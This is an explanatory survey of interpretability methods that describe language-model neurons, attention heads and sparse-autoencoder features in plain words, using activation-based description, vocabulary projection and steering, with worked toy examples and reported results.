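# Describing neural network components in natural language from their outputs

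## Components, their outputs, and what a description claims

Describing neural network components in natural language is a branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A large language model contains many thousands of small parts. Training determines how each part behaves but doesn't label its purpose, which researchers try to describe in a phrase or sentence of ordinary English. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey such descriptions for neurons, attention heads and learned features. There are far too many parts for people to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the descriptions.

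Traditionally, that second model based its descriptions on the inputs that activated a part most strongly. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes a recent shift towards using evidence of how the part affects the output of the model it belongs to. The two kinds of evidence can lead to quite different descriptions of the same part because of how a language model turns text into a prediction.

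### How a transformer scores the next word

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. What follows is, to a surprising degree, addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a stack of layers that each read the vector at a token's position, compute something from it and add the result back in. They call the running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it equals the original token vector *e* plus everything the layers so far have written:

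*x* = *e* + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + … + *o*ₙ

At the end, the model multiplies *x* by a word-scoring matrix called the unembedding matrix, *W*ᵤ. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If we ignore a rescaling step just before this multiplication, it distributes over the sum, so the scores are *W*ᵤ*e* + *W*ᵤ*o*₁ + … + *W*ᵤ*o*ₙ. Each layer's direct contribution to the scores is a separate term, so it makes sense to ask what one piece of the model adds to the answer. These terms capture only direct contributions, but later layers also take earlier outputs as input, so an early piece can change the final words entirely through its effect on later layers.

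A layer is either a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, made up of neurons, or an attention layer, made up of heads. A neuron computes a single number from a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, then writes back its own fixed vector multiplied by that number. A head moves information by reading from the residual stream at one token's position and writing to it at another's. It has no single fixed vector, and what it writes depends on what it reads, so a description of a head has to cover the whole mapping from inputs to outputs.

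Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in contexts with little in common. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to address this problem. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. Its encoder turns a vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined SAEs with as many as 262,000 entries in this list, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. Each entry is a feature and has a fixed vector in the decoder, much as a neuron has one in its layer.

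Features are less clearly defined than neurons. Neurons are part of the model itself, while a different SAE would split the same vectors into different features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for any meaningful information that can be extracted from a model's activations, while assuming little about what underlies it. "Component" is a convenient general term for neurons, heads and features.

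### What "output" can mean

"A component's output" can mean at least three things. One is the activation, the number *a* that a neuron or feature produces on a given input. Another is the vector it writes into the residual stream, which is *a* times its fixed vector *v*. A third is the change it causes in the words the model then produces. Output-based description concerns the written vector and the change in the words. The activation belongs to the older approach, because the texts that produce a high activation show what the component responds to.

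These quantities are connected, but knowing one is not enough to infer the others. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates strongly mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war. Someone who saw only those sentences would call it a business-competition feature and expect it to make a model talk about rivals and market share, while someone who saw only what it promotes would call it a war feature and expect it to activate on battlefield reports. Together, the sentences and the promoted concept suggest that the feature brings in war as a way of talking about business and social conflict, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

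The team's blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compares a feature to an entry in a key-value memory, in which certain inputs are the key and the concepts the feature promotes or suppresses are the value. It gives a second example from Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The feature's inputs include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year", so the natural reading is that it relates to phrases like "election year".

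A bare label such as "war" is ambiguous because it could be a claim about a component's inputs, its outputs or both. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, define the input claim exactly. A description picks out a set of texts, and it is true of a neuron if the neuron's activation is above zero on every test text in the set and on no test text outside it. "War" is a poor description of the business feature by that definition, but a good one as an output claim, which says that raising the component's activation moves the model's text towards what the description names. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, add a joint claim, called a functional interpretation, which describes the component as a mapping from the inputs that activate it to its effects on the output. The label "trade war" comes close to a functional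 interpretation of the business feature.

### The activation-based method

The standard way to describe a component starts from its activations. The modern form of this method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 text excerpts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 received excerpts with the neuron's activation marked at each token and wrote a short phrase to cover them.

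Then came the test. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the description along with some text and had to predict the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations *s* and the true ones *a*:

score = cov(*s*, *a*) / (σₛ σₐ)

A score of 1 means the simulated numbers rise and fall exactly with the real ones, and a score near 0 means the description didn't help predict them. For the business feature, a simulator given the phrase "competition between companies" should assign high numbers to a sentence about rival bidders and zeros to a recipe. This method is appealing because a phrase that lets another model predict the activations must carry some information about them.

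OpenAI's summary page of the same title reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of these descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than the ones people wrote. Scores also fell with depth, and Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10.

Even descriptions with high scores were often inaccurate. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the neurons that had scored 0.8 or higher and built new test sentences for each. They found that 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. This was partly a sampling problem, because the simulator's score came from only ten excerpts, five with the highest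 activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share *p* of all excerpts contains it, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* when *p* is small. For a token in one excerpt out of a thousand, that is about 0.5%. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but simulation scoring tends not to penalize it.

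Later pipelines fixed some of these problems but still collected examples, described them and scored the descriptions, in that order. Paulo and colleagues gave their describer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were clear but failed on weaker ones, while descriptions based on examples spread evenly over the activation range were sometimes too vague to be useful. They also replaced simulation with simpler questions. In detection, a model predicts whether a whole excerpt would activate the feature, and in fuzzing it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Both cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and fuzzing agreed better with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation). This approach is still in use. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a recent Gemini model 32-token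 windows around each feature's peak, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and asks for one concise description.

### Where it falls short

The method takes a lot of computation, because finding the inputs that activate a feature means running the target model over a large body of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that covering the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, even with a modest sample of 25,000 sequences. Vocabulary projection, which multiplies a component's vector by the word-scoring matrix and needs no text, takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, some 140 times fewer. Liu and colleagues point out that one scan serves every feature at once, so the computation is most burdensome for someone who wants to understand only a handful of features. It seems acceptable for a public catalogue of millions, and Paulo and colleagues put the describer's cost at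 only $200 per million features.

Dependence on the dataset is a more serious problem. A feature that never activates on the chosen text gets no description and is usually called "dead", but it may activate on other text. In one SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never activated over ten million tokens of web text, but only 1% never activated on a collection closer to the SAE's own training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for features of Gemma-2 2B that a public catalogue listed as dead, using the tokens each feature promotes as clues. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. Many "dead" features had therefore not been tested on the inputs that activate them. The dataset also limits descriptions of live features, though less visibly, because a describer can only generalise from the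 excerpts collected.

For output-based work, the most important limitation of activation-based descriptions is that they don't cover a component's effects. OpenAI acknowledged this from the start with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The activating excerpts would look identical either way. Huang and colleagues distinguished information that a component *encodes* from information that the model *uses*. When they intervened on GPT-2 XL's neurons, they found little or no evidence that the model used those neurons to process the described concepts.

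Some components are also easier to describe from their outputs than from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The feature activates in contexts where such a word is likely to come next, but to recognise those contexts a describer must more or less redo the model's own prediction. The feature's detection score was 0.6, while guessing would give about 0.5. This difficulty should grow as target models become more capable, because the computation leading up to a component may become very hard to follow even when the component's effect on the words stays simple.

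### From component to tested text

Activation-based and output-based methods follow the same steps. They collect evidence about a component, have a describer write a description from it, and test that description. The methods differ mainly in the evidence they use. For the business feature, the evidence could be the excerpts on competition, the tokens found by vocabulary projection, or passages the model writes under steering (raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model runs).

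Errors can enter at any step. The component may be a bad unit to describe, as a polysemantic neuron is, and then no short phrase will fit it. The evidence may be sparse or unrepresentative. The describer usually receives only the evidence, not the component itself, so it may fill gaps with general knowledge about the world. If it received only a list of tokens around "war" for the business feature, it could easily write "armed conflict between states", which summarizes the list fluently but misses the business meaning. The description may also be unclear, because ordinary language is vague. Huang and colleagues ask whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and two competent readers could disagree.

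The test of a description has to match what the description claims. An activation test checks whether a description predicts the inputs that activate a component. For the business feature, "armed conflict between states" should fail this test. An output test checks whether the description predicts what changes when the feature is stronger. The same phrase might well pass that test, because the steered text would be full of references to war. "Competition between companies" could pass the activation test and fail the output test.

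## Translating a component's output vector into vocabulary words

Vocabulary projection is the simplest kind of output evidence to collect because it needs only the model's weights. It takes the fixed vector *v* of a neuron or feature and applies only the model's last step to it, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The component promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. A describer then looks for what the tokens have in common.

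### The calculation

The scores are

*w* = *W*ᵤ LayerNorm(*v*)

where *W*ᵤ is the word-scoring matrix, with one row per token. LayerNorm is the rescaling step that comes just before the final multiplication. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned adjustments to each entry. Many newer models skip the subtraction.

In a toy model with three-entry vectors and a five-word vocabulary, one feature outputs *v* = (4, 0, −1). Subtracting the mean of its entries, 1, leaves (3, −1, −2), and dividing by their standard deviation, √(14/3) or about 2.16, gives (1.39, −0.46, −0.93). If we leave out the learned adjustments, a word's score is the dot product of its row of *W*ᵤ with this vector. The row for "war" is (2, 0, −1), so its score is 2 × 1.39 + 0 × (−0.46) + (−1) × (−0.93), or about 3.7.

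| Word | Row of *W*ᵤ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| war | (2, 0, −1) | 3.7 |
| battle | (2, 1, 0) | 2.3 |
| troops | (1, −1, 0) | 1.9 |
| the | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 |
| butter | (−1, 1, 1) | −2.8 |

A describer given "war", "battle" and "troops" as the top tokens and "butter" as the bottom one would probably write "military conflict". The order of the tokens matters more than their scores, because the size of the real effect also depends on how active the feature is and on the rest of the residual stream. When the model runs, LayerNorm acts on the whole stream, not on *v* alone.

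### From the logit lens to key-value memories

The idea goes back to the logit lens of 2020, which applies the final normalisation and the word-scoring matrix directly to the whole residual stream partway through the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the result as the token the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. The lens remains popular, and some automated research agents use it as a tool. But the residual stream depends on the input text and mixes the outputs of many components, so the lens doesn't describe any one of them.

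Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same multiplication to single neurons. They noticed that an MLP layer, which they call a feed-forward layer, has almost the same form as a lookup table:

MLP(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + *f*(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + …

Each neuron has a key *k*, which the layer compares with the residual stream *x*, and a value *v*, the fixed vector the neuron writes. The function *f* turns the comparison into the neuron's activation. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

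"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the 25 passages that activated each of 160 keys most strongly and found at least one pattern for every key. The researchers then compared each value's top token with the word that came next in the passage that activated its key most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word picked at random from the vocabulary. One value in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, and "each" was the next word in 68% of its key's top 50 passages, including one that ended with "bees and wasps resemble".

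*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a value vector's top tokens share a concept, which is a less strict test than matching the exact next word. The paper also derives how a single neuron changes a word's probability. A neuron with activation *m* and value vector *v* multiplies the word's weight by exp(*m* *e* · *v*), where *e* is the word's row of the word-scoring matrix. The model then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A score of 3.7, like that of "war" in the toy model, would multiply the word's weight by about 40.

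For 280 values, annotators marked any pattern that covered at least four of a value's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 value, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens belonged to a pattern, and in GPT-2 37% did. In lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, the annotators assigned 22.7% of the tokens to a pattern for the Wikipedia model and 16% for GPT-2. The real values are clearly more meaningful, but people can find themes in lists that have none, and so could a describer. In the Wikipedia model, all the patterns in the random lists were groups of names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary.

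Projecting a layer's whole output worked less well than projecting its neurons one at a time. Leaving aside function words and punctuation, annotators could assign only 19.7% of the top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. This suggests that neurons are a better unit of description than layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later found that neurons are also nearly as interpretable as learned features.

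The 2022 work by Geva and colleagues did not apply LayerNorm to the values. To check the effect, they compared each GPT-2 value's top 30 tokens with and without LayerNorm. On average, 64.5% of the tokens on either list were on both. With that much overlap, the two lists should usually share a theme, though some of the words a describer gets will differ.

### VocabProj

Gur-Arieh and colleagues automated the whole procedure and called it VocabProj. For a neuron, *v* is its value, and for an SAE feature, *v* is the feature's decoder vector. One matrix multiplication gives the scores. They then give the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to the describer, GPT-4o mini. They tell it that the list may contain noise, such as symbols and programming jargon, and ask for one specific sentence about the theme of the most relevant tokens. The top tokens for one feature in layer 23 of Gemma-2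 2B all related to games and players, and GPT-4o mini described the feature as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics".

Before settling on the decoder vector and *W*ᵤ, the team tried variants that used the SAE feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, or replaced *W*ᵤ with the model's embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors. They compared the variants on an activation test, and the decoder vector with *W*ᵤ did best by small margins. On Gemma-2 2B, 41% of descriptions passed with *W*ᵤ and 37% with the embedding matrix, and the confidence intervals overlapped. An activation test is an odd way to choose a method for describing outputs, and a different variant might do better on an output test. Even so, VocabProj's descriptions usually beat activation-based ones on output tests and lose to them on activation tests.

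### Attention heads

An attention head has no single vector to project. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, get around this by working out what the head would write for every token in the vocabulary. One part of a head determines which positions it reads from. The other part is a matrix, *W*ᵥₒ, that turns what the head reads into what it writes. If *E* holds the input vector of every token, then

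*M* = *E* *W*ᵥₒ *W*ᵤᵀ

is a table with a row for each token the head might read and a column for each token it might promote. (The ᵀ means that the word-scoring matrix is on its side, so that the dimensions fit.) Each row is a vocabulary projection of its own. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, *M* has some 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can simply read it.

The MAPS method searches the table in two ways. The first starts from a known relation, such as country to capital, and a list of pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). The head's score is the share of pairs whose second word is among the top entries in the first word's row, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for models with larger vocabularies. A head that scores at least 15% counts as implementing the relation.

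Elhelo and Geva tested whether these scores match what heads do on real text by giving six models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projecting each head's output onto the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores and the projected outputs was 0.85 for country to capital but only about 0.5 for company to product. For word to last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when heads could attend to the rest of the prompt as well as the word itself. A head's output in context may therefore differ from the output predicted from its weights for a word on its own.

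Removing heads from the running models gave stronger evidence. Pythia 12B normally completed 97% of the country-to-capital prompts correctly. It got none right without the heads identified by MAPS for that relation, but still got 95% right when the same number of random heads were removed. Accuracy on other relations barely changed, from 89% to 90%. The effect was weaker for copying a word, where accuracy fell from 100% to 68%.

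The second search doesn't need a predefined relation. MAPS ranks tokens by how much *W*ᵥₒ lengthens their vectors. It doesn't use the largest entries of *M* because tokens with long vectors get high scores whatever the head does, and many of the largest entries may come from a few rows. For each of the top 30 tokens, MAPS lists the five tokens that the head promotes most. GPT-4o then describes any pattern in the list or answers that there is none.

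GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps a unit of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". Others capitalise words or complete them, as in "inhib" to "inhibition". These descriptions cover both what a head reads and what it promotes, so they are functional interpretations as Liu and colleagues define them. In a human study, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a list contained a pattern. This tests how well GPT-4o reads lists, and a correct reading could still poorly describe what the head does on real text.

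A single phrase may also leave out much of what a head does. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads with at least one known relation had relations from more than one category, such as translation and grammar, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. MAPS also does not analyze the part of the head that determines where it reads from, so its descriptions don't cover when the head will act on a particular word.

### Early layers

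Projection is least reliable in early layers, because it misses any effect that passes through later layers. Suppose a feature near the start of the toy model writes (0, 3, 0), and a later layer responds to the second entry by writing the "war" vector, (4, 0, −1). The model then promotes "war". But if we project the early feature alone, "butter" and "the" score highest, at 1.4 each, and "war" scores −0.7.

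Something like this seems to happen in real models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggested it as a possible reason why values and next words hardly ever matched in the first ten layers of the Wikipedia model. Similarly, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, on a sample passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper attributes this to representational drift, meaning that the model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. To correct for drift, the tuned lens applies a small translation, trained for each layer, before the word-scoring matrix.

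In GPT-2, annotators found concepts in the value vectors of every layer, covering between 20% and 65% of the top tokens, so even lists from early layers can be readable. But a readable list isn't necessarily a good guide to the model's output, because the component's main effect may go through later layers that the projection skips.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a more recent correction, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer changes the final vector, and averages this effect over many texts and positions to get a matrix *J*. The lens multiplies the residual stream by *J* before the usual normalisation and word-scoring. In the toy model, *J* would map the early feature's second entry to the "war" vector, so "war" would score highest. Researchers designed the J-lens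 for whole activation states, but the same multiplication would work on a component's vector. Because *J* is an average, it would still miss effects that appear only in particular contexts.

Results for the J-lens are mixed so far. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and judged the J-lens better than the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the logit lens better at nearly every layer of GPT-2 small and medium. Those models are far smaller, so both findings could be right. Even supporters of the J-lens see room for improvement in early layers, where *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes its readouts as often noisy. The R-lens changes how the method traces effects back through the model, to reduce the errors that build up.

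### Functions with no word for them

Some components have functions that tokens can't describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect their method to work poorly on features that track a token's position in the text, for example. Elhelo and Geva give idioms as another example, since pairs of single tokens can't capture them.

The calculation doesn't show when it has failed. Every vector, even a random one, has 50 highest-scoring tokens, so a position feature would also produce a full list, and the describer would have to decide whether the list meant anything. MAPS allows GPT-4o to answer that there is no pattern. The VocabProj prompt doesn't mention that option and instructs the describer to disregard noise, find a cohesive theme and avoid generic answers. Given a meaningless list, a describer following those instructions seems likely to confidently describe a few tokens that happen to go together.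 Running the same prompt on random vectors would show how often this happens, much as the random lists did for the human annotators.

### Concepts longer than one token

Projection scores tokens one at a time, but many concepts take more than one token to write. The word-scoring matrix has a row for "black" and a row for "hole" but none for "black hole". Tokens can also be fragments of words, which are harder to interpret. One GPT-2 value has "transparency", "disclosure", "parency", "iquette" and "humility" among its top tokens, and a reader has to guess that "iquette" comes from "etiquette".

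Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, try to recover whole phrases from activation states. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the expected intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that word alone could just as well be part of "black coffee". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" loses the word order, because "hole black" would have the same average.

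The Concept Lens method works in two stages. It first takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each into a phrase, with the original prompt in context. It then ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the direction of the original activation. To compute each vector, it prompts the model to remember the phrase, adds the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and averages the activations over that sentence after subtracting their usual values.

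Gong and colleagues tested the second stage by splitting 500 ordinary single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". In all five models, the vector for the split word was closest to that of the original word in at least 98% of cases. The full method was less successful. On 2,400 prompts that each hinted at an unstated concept, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier approach that used a fixed list of concepts. These figures are fairly generous, because a phrase counted if it reached the top ten at any of a range of middle layers. The method failed mainly at proposing candidates. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases.

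The proposals also depend heavily on the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time, so a good candidate may come from the text rather than the activation. The scoring stage partly guards against this, since swapping in the activation from a different prompt while keeping the same candidates changed which phrase ranked highest. A fixed component has no prompt, so applying Concept Lens to neurons or features would require another way of proposing phrases.

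### Promoted or suppressed

The lowest-scoring tokens are useful only if the describer knows which ones they are. The VocabProj prompt presents all 100 tokens as related to the vector, without separating the highest-scoring half from the lowest-scoring half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts. If a feature's bottom tokens were all about war and its top tokens had no common theme, the description would probably be "military conflict", but amplifying the feature would produce less text about war. Labelling the two halves in the prompt would be an easy fix.

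The labels wouldn't be enough for neurons that can have negative activations, such as GPT-2's, because a negative activation reverses the whole ranking of tokens. At an activation of −0.5, the toy feature would promote "butter" and suppress "war". Geva and colleagues sometimes found negative activations among the ten neurons that contributed most to a layer's output in GPT-2. Many SAE features can't have negative activations, so their top tokens are always the promoted ones.

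Their results suggest that the top of the list usually matters more in MLP layers. When a word became GPT-2's leading candidate, the highest score it received from any of the ten dominant neurons averaged 8.5. When a word lost the lead, the ten neurons' scores for it averaged only 0.1, so other words seem to have overtaken it with little suppression. The last few layers were an exception, with strongly negative scores. Suppression is common in attention heads. Between 20% and 36% of the heads that MAPS classified suppress at least one relation. MAPS detects this by reversing the sign of a row before looking for its top tokens, but its automatic descriptions cover only what a head promotes.

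### Correlation and cause

Projection shows which words a component's vector points towards. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "correlative" because it changes nothing in the running model. Whether those words become more likely also depends on how active the component is and what the rest of the model does. In at least 68% of the examples that Geva and colleagues examined in the Wikipedia model, an MLP layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in the layer. Even an accurate list of the words a neuron points towards can contain none that its layer promotes.

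Projections can still be a good guide to intervention. In 2022, Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes picking ten GPT-2 values with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed those neurons' activations at 3 while the model wrote. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and the model became modestly worse at predicting ordinary text. When they instead used ten values whose top tokens an automatic toxicity filter had rated as harmless, the share fell only to 52.7%.

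## Amplifying or suppressing a component and describing the change

Steering gives a describer two outputs to compare, one from the altered model and one from an ordinary run. Unlike vocabulary projection, it captures effects that pass through later layers, and it can produce whole passages as evidence instead of a list of tokens. But researchers have to choose how strongly to amplify or suppress the component, and the description can depend on that choice.

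### Clamping, adding and removing

Clamping a feature means fixing its activation at a chosen value *m* in place of its natural value *a*. If everything else stays the same, including the error term (the part of the residual-stream vector *x* that the SAE fails to rebuild), the vector becomes

*x*′ = *x* + (*m* − *a*) *v*

The size of the change depends on how active the feature already was. The toy feature that promotes "war" writes (4, 0, −1) per unit of activation. Clamping it to 3 adds (10, 0, −2.5) at a token where its activation was 0.5, and (12, 0, −3) at a token where it was inactive. Ablating (removing) a feature usually means clamping it to zero, which in this example subtracts (2, 0, −0.5) at the first token and changes nothing at the second.

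The error term matters because some researchers replace the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which changes the model's activations before they edit any feature. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) notes that even the smallest SAE edit therefore has a nonzero size. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) keeps the error term in every intervention and uses mean-ablation, which sets a feature to its average activation on the task instead of to zero.

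Additive steering ignores the natural activation and adds the same amount everywhere:

*x*′ = *x* + *c* *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing by the vector's length ‖*v*‖ makes *c* the size of the change. This works for any direction, including a random one. A negative *c* suppresses the feature. Unlike removing the feature, this subtracts the same amount even where the feature is inactive, which in effect gives it a negative activation that many SAEs can't produce.

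Ablating a component tests what the model loses without it, but often shows no effect. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ablated single features in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and found that this rarely changed behaviour they already knew was tied to the feature. They suggest that an SAE may split one concept across several features, and that the model can recompute the same information at another token. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. However, steering shows what a feature can make the model do, and the model may not normally rely on the feature for that behaviour.

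### TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned clamping into a description method called TokenChange. They take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model processes the prompts normally, and they record the logit of every vocabulary token at all 1,024 positions. They then clamp the feature to *m*, run the same prompts again, and compute each token's average change:

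change(*t*) = average over positions of [logit of *t* with the clamp − logit of *t* without it]

The 20 tokens with the largest increases and the 20 with the largest decreases go to GPT-4o mini, which writes the description.

Clamping a feature changes what later layers compute, so TokenChange would return "war" for the toy model's early feature, whereas projection returned "butter" and "the".

In real models, the two methods often produce similar descriptions. For one Gemma-2 2B feature that activates on references to political events, both descriptions mentioned time periods such as weeks and weekends, though the one from TokenChange added "programming or markup elements". The descriptions differed more for another feature. Projection led to one about self-reflection and purpose, while TokenChange led to one about the word "general".

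TokenChange averages over random text, so if a feature promoted "war" only after "trade" or "bidding", the average change would be small because those words are rare. It also scores each token separately, as projection does, so a feature that makes the model write more formally could produce only a list of words with no obvious connection.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that TokenChange needs 9.9 × 10¹³ operations for all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, which would be even fewer than projection needs. By their own accounting, though, that is only enough to run the model on about 8,000 tokens, or eight clamped runs, and each clamped run serves only one feature. Their activation-based scan covers 3.2 million tokens but serves every feature at once. TokenChange should therefore need far less computation than the scan for a handful of features, but more beyond roughly 3,000.

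### Describing whole steered texts

Besides examining the logits, researchers can have the steered model generate text and a describer read it. Danilov and colleagues did this to study how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant persona and the characters it plays. Four of their 12 prompts asked about the assistant's identity, four assigned a character to play, and four asked for a story. For each feature, they added or subtracted twice its highest activation in their dataset and generated three texts per prompt in each direction.

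Another model, Qwen-3.7 Max, then read the 72 steered texts alongside 36 unsteered ones. For each combination of prompt type and steering direction, it described the most coherent change and listed the texts that showed it. The researchers kept a feature only if, in at least two of the six groups, at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the effect. They then inspected the remaining features by hand.

Some effects would be almost impossible to recognise from a token list. Several features in layer 9 make the model step out of character and comment on how it would play the role. With another feature, characters keep their identity but repeatedly ask whether they can help, as an assistant would.

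To check the describer, a person labelled 191 texts from 25 features. The annotator saw the effect in 90% of the texts that Qwen had marked as showing it, and Qwen had marked 98% of the texts where the annotator saw it. A second annotator agreed with the first on 93% of the texts. The annotators could see Qwen's description of the effect, so the check tests whether the texts fit that description. Someone who hadn't seen it might have described the effect differently.

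A describer looking for a change may also find one no matter which direction is steered. Danilov and colleagues therefore applied the same steering procedure to 50 random directions per layer. Depending on the layer, between 40% and 72% of them passed the consistency requirement, so a consistent effect is weak evidence that a feature is special. The kind of effect was more informative. At least 69% of the random directions that passed had effects too weak or too varied across prompts to classify, compared with at most 26% of the real features. No random direction brought out the assistant, but a few produced concepts that sound reasonable, such as "burdens" and "simplification".

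### How hard to push

The toy model shows why strength matters. Suppose that on some prompt it gives "the" a probability of 90% and "war" only 1%. If we ignore the final rescaling, steering at strength *k* adds *k* times each word's projection score to its logit, with these results:

| Strength | war | battle | troops | the | butter | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 90% | 6% | 0 |
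| 1 | 33% | 16% | 5% | 45% | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 12.3 |

At strength 1 the output is full of military words, but the model still often writes "the", which fits the prompt. At strength 4 it would write "war" almost every time. The feature also promotes "battle", but as strength increases, the probability of "battle" rises to 16% and then falls, because "war" has a higher score and takes most of the probability. A describer would probably write "military conflict" at strength 1 and "the word war" at strength 4.

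Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this pattern holds for most words in a simplified transformer, and their experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words within it, which suggests that some strengths produce text that is about the concept but still varied. The peaks also shift with context, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another.

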